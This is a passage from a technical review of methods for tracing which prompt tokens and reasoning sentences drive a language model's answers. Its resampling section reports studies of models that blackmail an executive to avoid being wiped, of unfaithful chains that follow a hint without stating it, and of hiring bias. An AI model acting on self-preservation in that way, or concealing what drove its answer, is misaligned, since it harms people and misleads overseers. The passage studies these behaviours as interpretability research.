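Suppose a single attention head reads three tokens that come before an answer: "Albert" and "16" from the pizza question, and "32" from the reasoning. The tokens pass on the vectors $(10, 0)$, $(0, 10)$ and $(5, 5)$, and the answer attends to them with weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Their contributions are therefore $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3.5, 3.5)$, which add up to $(5.5, 4.5)$, with a size of $5.5 + 4.5 = 10$. Without the contribution from "32", the size would be 3, so "32" scores 7. By the same method, "Albert" scores 2 and "16" scores 1. Dividing each score by their total of 10 gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

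Hop 1 asks what went into the state at "32". Suppose the same calculation gives "Albert" a share of 0.1 and "16" a share of 0.9. Then

$$\text{Albert: } 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27, \qquad \text{16: } 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73$$

Before the hop, "16" has half as much credit as "Albert", and afterwards it has nearly three times as much. In a real chain, hop 1 would leave part of the credit on earlier reasoning tokens, and moving it on would take another hop. Pan and colleagues use only one hop in their main experiments and discard the credit that remains on those tokens.

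### Speed and accuracy

In the latest version of their paper, Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace traced a 5,000-token response in under 20 seconds. The next fastest method, Information Flow Routes, took over 38 minutes. It uses the same kind of proximity measure as FlashTrace but handles one target token at a time. FlashTrace's speed advantage seems to depend on long targets. On question-answering prompts of 2,048 tokens, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds and relevance propagation took 1.2, although relevance propagation's rankings were much worse.

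The gain in accuracy was largest when the model had to follow a chain of assignments:

| Task | Recovery with FlashTrace | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Follow 4 assignments | 75.5% | 25.3% |
| Follow 10 assignments | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| Answer questions from several passages (HotpotQA) | 38.4% | 33.5% |
| Find 2 values of one key | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Find 8 different keys | 7.5% | 7.6% |

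On the last task, no method beat the 10% that a random ranking would recover.

Mathematics problems have no marked source tokens, so Pan and colleagues used a deletion test called RISE. It deletes the highest-ranked prompt tokens, 5% at a time, and records how probable the original reasoning and answer remain. A lower average is better, because deleting important tokens should make that reasoning and answer less probable. On competition mathematics, FlashTrace and Information Flow Routes scored nearly the same, at 0.348 and 0.354. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that need several steps, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and Information Flow Routes 0.146.

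It's less clear that the recursive hops explain FlashTrace's gains. On MoreHopQA, it scored 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. A second deletion test, which also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the sizes of the drops, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop. These numbers don't fit the paper's claim that recursion significantly improves faithfulness. Summing over the whole answer seems to matter more. On HotpotQA, tracing only the last token reduced recovery from 38.4% to 16.1%. However, Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops only on MoreHopQA. Recursion may still explain the large gains on chains of assignments, where the answer depends on the prompt through several written steps.

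The FlashTrace paper also describes two situations in which the method does badly. It can give formatting and connecting words more credit than their meaning justifies. And when many tokens each contribute a little evidence, it spreads the credit thinly and may leave important tokens out of the top ranks, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for cumulative effects.

### Adding up every path

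Walker and Ewetz had already proposed a more complete way to pass credit back, called CAGE. It treats each sentence of the prompt and response as a node in a graph. Any existing attribution method can supply the scores for how much each generated sentence depends on each earlier one. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that every generated sentence has incoming weights that sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these weights, the total influence along all paths is

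$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum ends because a sentence can't influence an earlier one. With the weights from the pizza example, CAGE gives 0.27 and 0.73, the same as one hop of FlashTrace, because no path in that example has more than one intermediate step.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems into which they had inserted the sentence "Unrelated sentence." several times. They measured coverage, meaning how many of the real problem sentences received a fair share of the credit. CAGE beat the corresponding direct method in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the benefit depended heavily on the method used to compute the scores. For Qwen 3 8B, CAGE raised coverage from 0.230 to 0.425 when the scores came from deleting sentences, but coverage was 0.58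 with or without CAGE when they came from integrated gradients.

CAGE needs its two constraints to keep the calculation stable. When Walker and Ewetz allowed negative weights and dropped the scaling, values exploded and signs flipped back and forth along the paths. But without negative weights, a sentence that made the answer less likely can't get a negative score. And because the scaling makes every generated sentence pass on exactly one unit of credit, a stock phrase that hardly depends on anything before it passes on as much as a calculation that depends entirely on one line of the prompt. The final shares therefore rank the prompt's sentences but don't measure how much the answer depended on the prompt as a whole.

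Adding up all paths may help when evidence is thinly spread. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar sum to models that read images as well as text. In one example, a model's reasoning about a picture drew on an officer's cap. Direct credit ranked the image patch showing the cap 164th out of 176. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd, because many intermediate words, such as "wearing" and "badge", each carried a little of the cap's influence. On one of six benchmarks, deleting image and text tokens in ranked order gave a score of 0.180, which is better than FlashTrace's 0.204. The method also rescales the credit between image and text, so path summing may not account for the whole improvement.

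### Changing the prompt or removing a sentence

All of these methods pass credit from the answer back through the reasoning to the prompt. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of absorption by making the whole response the target. It runs the model over the same response twice, once after the real prompt and once after a prompt in which an end-of-text marker replaces every token whose influence is being measured. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Reasoning tokens can't absorb any of the credit because they are part of the response being explained.

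DeltaTrace divides the measured difference exactly by replacing the slopes of ordinary backpropagation with slopes between the two runs. Suppose one operation squares its input, which is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the real one. The output rises by 8. The ordinary slope at 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 12. The slope between the two points is 4, which gives the correct rise of 8. When two inputs of an operation change together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. The resulting scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured difference.

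On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on the RISE test in 10 of 13 tasks and worse in the three that ask for several different keys. On competition mathematics it scored 0.232 against FlashTrace's 0.349 (lower is better), a much larger gain than FlashTrace had made over older methods. The test favours DeltaTrace somewhat, because RISE, like DeltaTrace, uses the probability of the whole response, while FlashTrace starts from the answer. But Liang and colleagues also report that DeltaTrace found more of the marked evidence than FlashTrace on six retrieval tasks, by 6 to 24 percentage points.

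Neither run in DeltaTrace changes the reasoning, so it can't rank one reasoning sentence against another. AttriCoT can. This is the method in which Wei and colleagues remove sentences one at a time and measure what happens to later ones. They present it as a structural causal model, meaning a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. For a generated sentence $y_t$, the equation is

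$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau]$$

where $[x_s]$ is 1 if prompt sentence $s$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $[y_\tau]$ is the same for an earlier sentence of the response. The log-probability is an average over the tokens of $y_t$. In the basic version, fitting these equations is almost a formality. Each coefficient comes out as the drop in log-probability when that one sentence is missing.

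Fitting matters more once the program also removes pairs. Suppose two sentences both state that the large pizzas have 32 slices. Removing either changes nothing, but removing both lowers the log-probability of a later sentence by 2. A linear equation can't represent this redundancy, but fitting one to all four combinations of keeping and removing them would at least give each sentence a coefficient of 1 instead of 0. The program would probably never try that pair, because a text of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and the extended version samples only 100 of them. This may be why the extended version scored at most about 1% higher than the basic version on grade-school mathematics.

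To test the rankings, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier sentences in order of importance and measured how far the log-probability of each later sentence fell. Across four models on the same mathematics problems, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of an earlier masking method that compares whole probability distributions. AttriCoT should do well on this test because it fits the same quantity that the test measures. The researchers also had GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, rank the sentences by reading them. Its best rankings scored only 43% to 66% as high as AttriCoT's, so how sentences depend on each other is hard to judge from their wording.

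The first sentences of a response depended heavily on the prompt. This dependence then fell before rising again to a peak 50% to 80% of the way through the response. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model had found an answer by then and was checking it against the question. The peak came later on harder problems, which fits this explanation, but they haven't tested it.

### Influence at turning points

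A long chain contains many sentences that matter little to its course. In Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change, or DRTC, Chang therefore measures influence only at points where the model could easily have gone another way. Each position in the chain gets a score:

$$u_t = H_t + (1 - m_t) + 0.5\,S_t$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The margin $m_t$ is the gap between the two most likely tokens. $S_t$ measures how much the model's average predictions differ between the five tokens before position $t$ and the five after it. The pivots are the eight highest-scoring positions that are at least four tokens apart.

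For each pivot and each earlier 16-token piece of the chain, the program blocks attention from the pivot to that piece in every layer and head. Nothing else changes. It then compares the pivot's log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary with and without the block. To decide whether the piece pushed the model along its actual course or away from it, Chang defines a direction $g$ that runs from the predictions at the first pivot to those at the last. The score of a piece $c$ is

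$$\mathrm{DRTC}(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \omega_k\, r_{k,c}\, \bigl\langle s_k - s_k^{(-c)},\ g \bigr\rangle$$

Here $s_k$ and $s_k^{(-c)}$ are the log-probabilities with and without access to the piece, and the angle brackets measure how far their difference points along $g$. The weight $\omega_k$ is larger for more uncertain pivots, and $r_{k,c}$ is larger if blocking access to the piece lowers the probability of the pivot's top token.

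In one chain, the problem was about a polynomial with rational coefficients and irrational roots. The highest-scoring piece stated that such roots must come in pairs, which is the key to the solution. This is encouraging, but the direction $g$ depends on next-token predictions at only two places, and these may differ because a number was expected next at one and a comma at the other. Chang tried several other ways to calculate the direction, and the rankings hardly changed.

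In four small models, each tested on 24 problems, the influence was moderately concentrated. The median Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all pieces matter equally and close to 1 when a single piece has all the influence, was between 0.50 and 0.58. Chang found that the top piece accounted for 7% to 10% of the total influence and the top 5% of pieces for 23% to 28%. This is more concentrated than random scores would be, but not by a huge margin. Scores drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with their signs ignored, would have a Gini coefficient of 0.41 and put 15% of the total in the top 5% of pieces. Part of the concentration also reflects distance, since pieces next to a pivot scored two to three times as high as pieces further away.

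As a control, Chang kept the same pivots but blocked a random stretch of the chain instead of the stretch the method had linked to each pivot. Blocking the linked stretches had larger effects in all four models, by 4% to 20%, but the confidence intervals overlapped in three. A larger test used 500 competition problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose chains had a median length of 2,694 tokens. The linked stretch had the larger effect in 355 problems, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The top 5% of pieces, about eight in a chain of median length, accounted for 21% of the influence. Chang did not match the random stretches to the linked ones by distance from the pivot, so distance could account for some of the difference.

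The rankings also depend on the number of pivots. The median rank correlation with the original eight-pivot ranking was 0.34 with four pivots and 0.73 with twelve. I would therefore use DRTC to find passages worth a closer look, but not treat the exact order as a finding.

Chang's main caveat is that the block doesn't remove information that other hidden states have already absorbed from a piece. In DeLise and Cromelin's experiment, models recovered a code after its cache entries were gone, which suggests that such states can pass information over long distances. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a piece didn't matter.

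### Likely text and important text

All of these methods keep the text fixed, so they miss the influence that earlier text has by changing what the model writes next. FlashTrace and CAGE are meant to make up for this by multiplying influence along paths. If the prompt made a sentence likely, and that sentence made the answer likely, the prompt gets credit for the answer. This works when the intermediate sentence is the only way to the answer, as "32" may be in the pizza problem. But suppose the prompt suggests making a table, and the model makes one and reaches 48. The suggestion gets credit for 48 because it made the table likely and the table made 48 likely, even if the model would otherwise have written an equation and reached the same answer.

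The usual tests don't catch this mistake. RISE deletes prompt tokens and checks whether the original response becomes less likely. Deleting the suggestion would make the table less likely, so the ranking would pass regardless of what the model would have answered without the suggestion.

DeltaTrace and AttriCoT measure changes in log-probability more directly, but they count every token on the same scale. Suppose one remark in a prompt raises the probability that the model writes "so" instead of "thus" from 0.6 to 0.9, and another raises the probability that it picks a sound method instead of a poor one from 0.6 to 0.9. Both remarks add 0.41 to the log-probability of the text, so they get the same credit at those tokens. Only the second has much effect on whether the answer is right, and detecting that requires letting the model continue from the other choice and checking the answer it reaches.

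## What does regenerating the rest of a chain show about one step?

Researchers can test whether a sentence affected the answer by cutting the chain just before it and having the model write the rest again, which they call resampling. The model can choose different words each time, so resampling captures the sentence's influence through the text that follows, which fixed-text analysis leaves out. With the number of rollouts researchers usually collect, however, resampling reliably detects only sentences with large effects.

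### Cutting the chain and continuing it

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of a sentence $S_i$ in four steps:

1. Keep the prompt and everything before $S_i$, and let the model write 100 continuations to a final answer. Each begins with a new sentence $T_i$.
2. Put $S_i$ back and let the model write 100 continuations from just after it.
3. In the first group, keep only the continuations in which $T_i$ means something different from $S_i$.
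4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

For the third step, a separate network turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if the similarity of their vectors is below the median for the dataset, which is about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For the fourth, Bogdan and colleagues use the KL divergence between the two sets of answers and call the result counterfactual importance:

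$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here $A'$ is the answer without $S_i$ and $A$ is the answer with it. The continuations that start after one sentence also serve as the continuations that start just before the next, so a chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations.

If we skip the third step and compare success rates, the difference between the two groups estimates the advantage of the sentence. The third step changes what the difference means, because it compares the sentence with its alternatives instead of with the model's average behaviour. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, prove that the two quantities have a simple relation. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ next, then

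$$Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \neq a}\bigl[Q(s,a')\bigr] = \frac{A(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}$$

In the earlier example, the model picks method A with probability 0.6, and this choice has an advantage of 0.24. Dividing the advantage by 0.4, the probability of picking method B, gives 0.60, which is the gap between a 90% success rate with method A and 30% with method B. If the model picked method A with probability 0.98, the gap would still be 0.60, but the advantage would be only 0.012. The gap would also be hard to measure, because only about two of the 100 continuations would use method B.

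A step can have a low advantage even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that is certain to work out part of a logical expression correctly, so that step has zero advantage.

KL divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a helpful sentence from a harmful one. It also rises when a sentence moves rollouts from one wrong answer to another, even if the success rate stays the same.

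### Which sentences matter in mathematics?

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because resampling can't show much if the model always succeeds or always fails. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences, and left out everything after the point where the model gave the same answer in over 98% of rollouts.

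Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model backtracked, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but mattered less. By the time a model writes "16 × 6 = 96", an earlier sentence has usually committed it to that calculation, so it would have written much the same line in most rollouts.

An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, gives a different ranking. By this measure, calculations matter most, because the model can't state a result before working it out. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model started from the fact that each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate in rollouts fell between sentences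 6 and 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. It went on to get 419,430 and then the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods based on attention, to see whether they would pick out the same sentences. In the first, they found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, and that most of these heads focus on the same ones. The heads attended most to sentences that express planning, doubt or checking. But this attention had a correlation of only 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. In the second method, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of each later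 sentence changed. The results had a correlation of 0.20 with resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

The researchers consider the blocking method's correlations with resampling substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and the resampling results are noisy. The agreement is probably real, because the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the rankings, so attention is a poor substitute for resampling. Receiver heads also favour certain positions in the chain, and blocking attention puts the model in conditions that don't occur in ordinary use.

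### Forks at single tokens

In an earlier study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled at individual tokens. They used GPT-3.5's answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in an answer, they tried each token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. This used about a million tokens per answer.

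Regenerating the rest of a chain can reveal "forking tokens", where a different choice leads to a very different outcome. One question asked the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia", after which almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Some forks were much less obvious. In a word problem about electricity use, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a bracket. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers on a task about joining the last letters of names, 27% on grade-school mathematics and none on a task about coin flips.

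Unlikely forks also add up over a response. If $h_t$ is the probability that the model draws a token at position $t$ that would greatly change the outcome, the chance of getting through $T$ positions without one is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

If each of 100 positions has a 2% chance of a change, the chance of no change at any of them is only 13%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that the average chance of no change was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. They counted only large changes, which for a question with two possible answers means a shift of about 42 percentage points in each answer's probability. So a response can depend on chance at many points even if the model seems certain of its answer by the end.

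### Ideas that come back

After a researcher deletes a sentence, the model may express the same idea again later in the chain. The answer then stays the same, and the deleted sentence looks unimportant even if its idea decided the outcome. Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's "resilience", the number of times they have to intervene before it stays out of the chain. They resample from the sentence that expresses the idea, then find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, they resample again from the new sentence. They stop counting when no similar sentence appears.

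Macar and colleagues tested whether sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" drove a model's decision to blackmail. They used a fictional scenario in which the model works as a company's email assistant and reads that an executive who is having an affair will wipe it at 5 pm. For each of four open models, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

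These sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four interventions. Macar and colleagues then recalculated importance using only rollouts in which the removed idea never came back. Ordinary counterfactual importance had been about the same for every type of sentence. With the idea kept out, sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more, while those about survival had a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. That is less than the average of about 0.01 expected by chance between two groups of 100 rollouts drawn from the same evenly split distribution.

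Planning sentences score high partly because of how the measure is defined. It is hard to write a blackmail email without first writing something like a plan for one, so rollouts without such a plan will rarely end in blackmail, regardless of what else leads the model toward it.

The low score for survival sentences is more surprising, and Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences rationalise a decision instead of causing it. However, deleting the sentence leaves the description of the planned shutdown in the prompt. The model's hidden states could still represent a preference for avoiding the shutdown, and that preference could affect each later sentence without being stated. The experiment therefore shows that writing the motive down makes little difference, but the motive itself may still matter. Macar and colleagues also say that their result doesn't settle whether these models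 act to preserve themselves.

### Sentences the model might have written itself

Researchers often test a chain by inserting a sentence, such as an expression of doubt, and watching what the model does next. Macar and colleagues compared off-policy insertions with on-policy ones, which the model could plausibly have produced at that point. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations from the same place and kept those with the meaning they wanted. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context.

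In the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the model carried out the act. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. Macar and colleagues also classified what happened in the text just after each insertion:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
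|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |

In the slides for their conference talk, Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to error correction, meaning that the model ignores or overwrites odd sentences in its chain. The mathematics results don't fit this explanation well, because there the model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often.

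On-policy sentences may also work better because they are more specific to the context. One of them, "However, that's speculative", came right after a speculative idea about obtaining a passcode, and the model dropped the idea. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere in a chain. In a further test, insertions written by an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities still had less effect than on-policy sentences, so making a sentence likely is apparently not enough to match their effect.

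At least in decision-making scenarios, a weak response to a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that the chain doesn't matter. On-policy sentences are also the right comparison for estimating an advantage, because it depends only on what the model would have written.

### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues took chains that gave a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They moved longer and longer openings of these chains to a prompt without the hint and had the model finish each one 100 times. For this transplant experiment, they used 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common, based on 100 responses to each question with the hint and 100 without.

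*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a blog post on an earlier version of the experiment, illustrates the result with a chain of 30 sentences. The model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time when given none of the sentences and 30% of the time when given the first eight. The share generally rises as more sentences are added. Macar and colleagues call the hint's effect subtle, diffuse and cumulative. They suggest that each time the model chooses a fact or phrase, the hint makes it slightly more likely to choose one that favours the hinted answer.

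This may well be right, but the rise alone doesn't support it, because Macar and colleagues chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. We can calculate the effect of such a choice for chains from a single prompt. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the chain will end in a particular answer. Among all the chains, $V_t$ doesn't rise or fall on average. If we keep only chains that do end in that answer, each possible next step becomes more common in proportion to how much it favours the answer, and the average becomes

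$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{t+1} \mid s_t,\ \text{chain ends in the answer}\bigr] = V_t + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1} \mid s_t)}{V_t}$$

The last term is never negative, so the average cannot fall. In the example with two methods, the chance of a right answer starts at 0.66. After the choice of method, it still averages 0.66 among all chains, but it averages 0.79 among chains that end up right.

The transplanted chains came from a different prompt, but with them too, the rate at which the model gives the answer must rise from its unhinted level, perhaps 10%, to nearly 100% once the text states the answer, so only the shape of the rise could reveal something about the hint.

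The average curve would climb smoothly even if each of 40 chains had a single sudden jump at a different place, so the individual curves are better evidence. Macar and colleagues plotted ten and report that the share usually rose gradually, with no spike at any one sentence. With 100 completions at each cut, the standard error of each point is at most five percentage points, so a jump of 40 points would be easy to see. We can therefore be fairly confident that most of these chains had no single decisive sentence.

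Chains without a hint often show the same gradual rise, though. Du and colleagues classified how models reach wrong answers to mathematics problems, calling a rise sudden if one step accounted for at least half of it. In Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode on, 59% of wrong responses rose gradually and 24% suddenly. With reasoning off, sudden rises were more common than gradual ones in all three model sizes they tested. The transplant experiment used different models and problems, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But a gradual rise seems to be normal when a reasoning model goes wrong, and is not by itself a sign of a hint.

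Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found sharper changes. In several families of reasoning models, the answer often went from a passing guess to a stable, confident choice in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. However, they measured the answer's probability at the end of each step instead of regenerating the rest of the chain. Like a forced answer, that probability can jump when a calculation finishes, even if the model was already likely to reach that result.

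Macar and colleagues report no matching curves for unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer, although some of their 100 unhinted responses to each question probably did. Besides noting that "Wait" was rarer in hinted chains, they make two other comparisons in their blog post. The sentences that most increased the share of hinted answers also tended to be those that the hint had made more likely. This is the closest comparison to the missing control, but they give no figures for it. A classifier using only word counts also distinguished hinted from unhinted chains with 65% to 75% accuracy. This evidence shows that the hint changed the reasoning, but not how much of the gradual rise it caused.

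With a small change to the design, the researchers could answer that question without any unhinted chains. They would transplant a random sample of hinted chains, including those that resisted the hint. Suppose the hint raises the share of a wrong answer from 10% to 30%. As more of each chain was transplanted, the average share would rise from 10% to near 30%. Unhinted chains sampled at random would stay at 10% on average, so the hint would account for the whole 20-point rise. The average after eight sentences would show how much of the hint's effect those sentences carried.

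It is important to remove the hint from the prompt in such an experiment, which Du and colleagues did not do. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and added a sentence saying that an expert disagreed. The model sided with the expert 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the sentence. Adding the sentence also reduced the share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, from 58% to 15%. In their example, the model was almost certain to agree with the expert before it wrote its first sentence, so no later step could make agreement much more likely, and resampling each step would not have revealed the largest influence on the answer.

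### How small an effect can resampling detect?

Suppose a researcher compares two groups of $n$ rollouts, with success rates near 50%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. The number of rollouts needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

| Rollouts in each group | Smallest difference reliably detected |
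|---|---|
| 50 | 28 percentage points |
| 100 | 20 percentage points |
| 392 | 10 percentage points |
| 1,570 | 5 percentage points |
| 39,200 | 1 percentage point |

The usual 100 rollouts are enough to detect a turning point like sentence 13 in the hexadecimal problem. Measuring effects of one percentage point at every sentence of a 144-sentence chain would take more than five million rollouts.

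Testing many sentences also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about seven of 144 sentences with no effect would appear to matter. Du and colleagues checked for this by splitting their 50 rollouts per step into two halves. Only 10% to 36% of the steps that passed an ordinary test in one half also passed it in the other.

To solve this, they looked for stretches of the chain in which the probability of the final answer stays about the same, and pooled the rollouts in each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. They call a step consequential if the probability very likely changed by more than 10 percentage points at that step. This worked well for large jumps, and 97% to 99% of the steps found in one half of the rollouts passed again in the other half. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 2% of steps were consequential with reasoning off and about 0.5% with it on.

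But this method can't detect a build-up of small effects, because it assumes that the probability moves only in jumps. In simulated chains where every step moved the probability by 5 percentage points, it labelled a step in only 0.22% of chains. When the probability climbed steadily over five steps, the method usually attributed the rise to just one of them. So the low share of consequential steps isn't evidence that the rest of the chain has little effect in total.

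Detecting the combined effect of many sentences takes far fewer rollouts if it is measured directly. Suppose 30 sentences each add 1.5 percentage points and together raise the share of an answer from 30% to 75%. Detecting one of these effects would take over 17,000 rollouts in each group. Detecting the total takes only 100 rollouts before the first sentence and 100 after the last, because the 45-point difference is about seven times its standard error. A transplant experiment measures the total in this way. Its error doesn't grow with the number of sentences between the two cuts, whereas adding up 30 separate measurements, each with its own fresh rollouts, would give a standard error of about 37 points. However, the total doesn't show which sentences contributed.

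Researchers can also combine similar sentences from many chains. Macar and colleagues did this in a study of how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They used eight résumés, each with four names that suggested different combinations of gender and ethnicity. They generated 500 chains for each pair of résumé and name, and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped the sentences by meaning and calculated how much each group changed the share of "yes" decisions.

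A reminder in the chain that the question was only whether to interview the applicant made the model more likely to say yes for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 percentage points. A statement that one applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points. Many of the listed effects are only one or two points, which is probably too small to trust, since the standard error is about 1.6 points for a sentence that appears once in each of the 2,000 chains for a résumé. For example, stating the applicant's name had a positive effect for some résumés and a negative effect for others.

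This study also shows why we shouldn't judge a sentence's importance by how often a particular outcome follows it. After "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already led the model to that decision.

The pooled effects helped explain a bias that the chains almost never mention. Sentences that the model wrote more often about Black women than about White men tended to have more positive effects on the decision, which matches the direction of the bias earlier studies found. The correlation was a modest 0.25. In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between the two groups on average. That analysis didn't use resampling, and its result was significant for only five of the eight résumés, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

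### Predicting importance without resampling

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to predict its results. Du and colleagues trained language models to predict them from the text alone. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that their better predictors ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. In responses that ended in a right answer, the figure was only 8% to 16%, though still above the roughly 2% expected from a random choice. Models often settle on a wrong answer in the sentence that states it, and such sentences are easy to recognise, which may partly explain the difference.

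Hidden states may be a better source. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that small probes can reliably predict resampling-based importance from a model's activations, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues used probes to predict whether a step could be removed, and found that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed the step without the text before it. They also found that probes could predict which steps mattered in one model's chain from the activations of another model that had only read it. The information must therefore be available from the text, even if a language model asked to judge the steps fails to find it.

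*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* also argues that successful probes make it more likely that importance scores reflect the model's own computation and not the way researchers measure importance. This doesn't follow without further checks. Planning sentences have higher scores than calculations on average, and Bogdan and colleagues found that probes can easily tell such sentence types apart. A probe could therefore predict the scores fairly well by recognising a sentence's type, without detecting what that particular sentence does. Nikankin and colleagues found little correlation between importance and sentence type, but they measured importance by removability.

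In principle, a probe could learn about effects too small to measure individually. If it trains on thousands of estimated advantages, the random errors are as often positive as negative and largely cancel out. This wouldn't work as well with KL divergence. It can't be negative, so noise makes a sentence with no effect look slightly important.

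## Can the final outcome be credited to particular neurons and features?

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the outcome, but not which components led the model to write that sentence. Researchers could test components the same way, by ablating one, letting the model write complete answers (rollouts) and counting how many are right, but this quickly takes too much compute. One layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has 1,536 coordinates, so looking for 10-percentage-point effects on accuracy with 392 rollouts per coordinate would take about 600,000 rollouts. Most single coordinates probably have much smaller effects, which would take even more rollouts to detect.

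Li and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effects of all the components in a layer at once, from a few rollouts per question. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), finds features that the model seems to need for mathematics. They attribute its success to the way it tracks effects across the whole chain, but their experiments don't establish that this is the reason.

### From the outcome back to activations

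The ordinary policy gradient measures how the expected outcome changes with the model's weights. IPG measures how it changes with the activations. The derivation carries over because a hidden state can affect the outcome only by changing the probabilities of tokens. If $h_{t,i}$ is component $i$ at step $t$, Li and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t; h_t)\Bigr]$$

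The gradient is positive if raising the component favours tokens that improve the model's chances over tokens that harm them.

This gives only the slope at the current activation. IPG therefore borrows the path from integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero:

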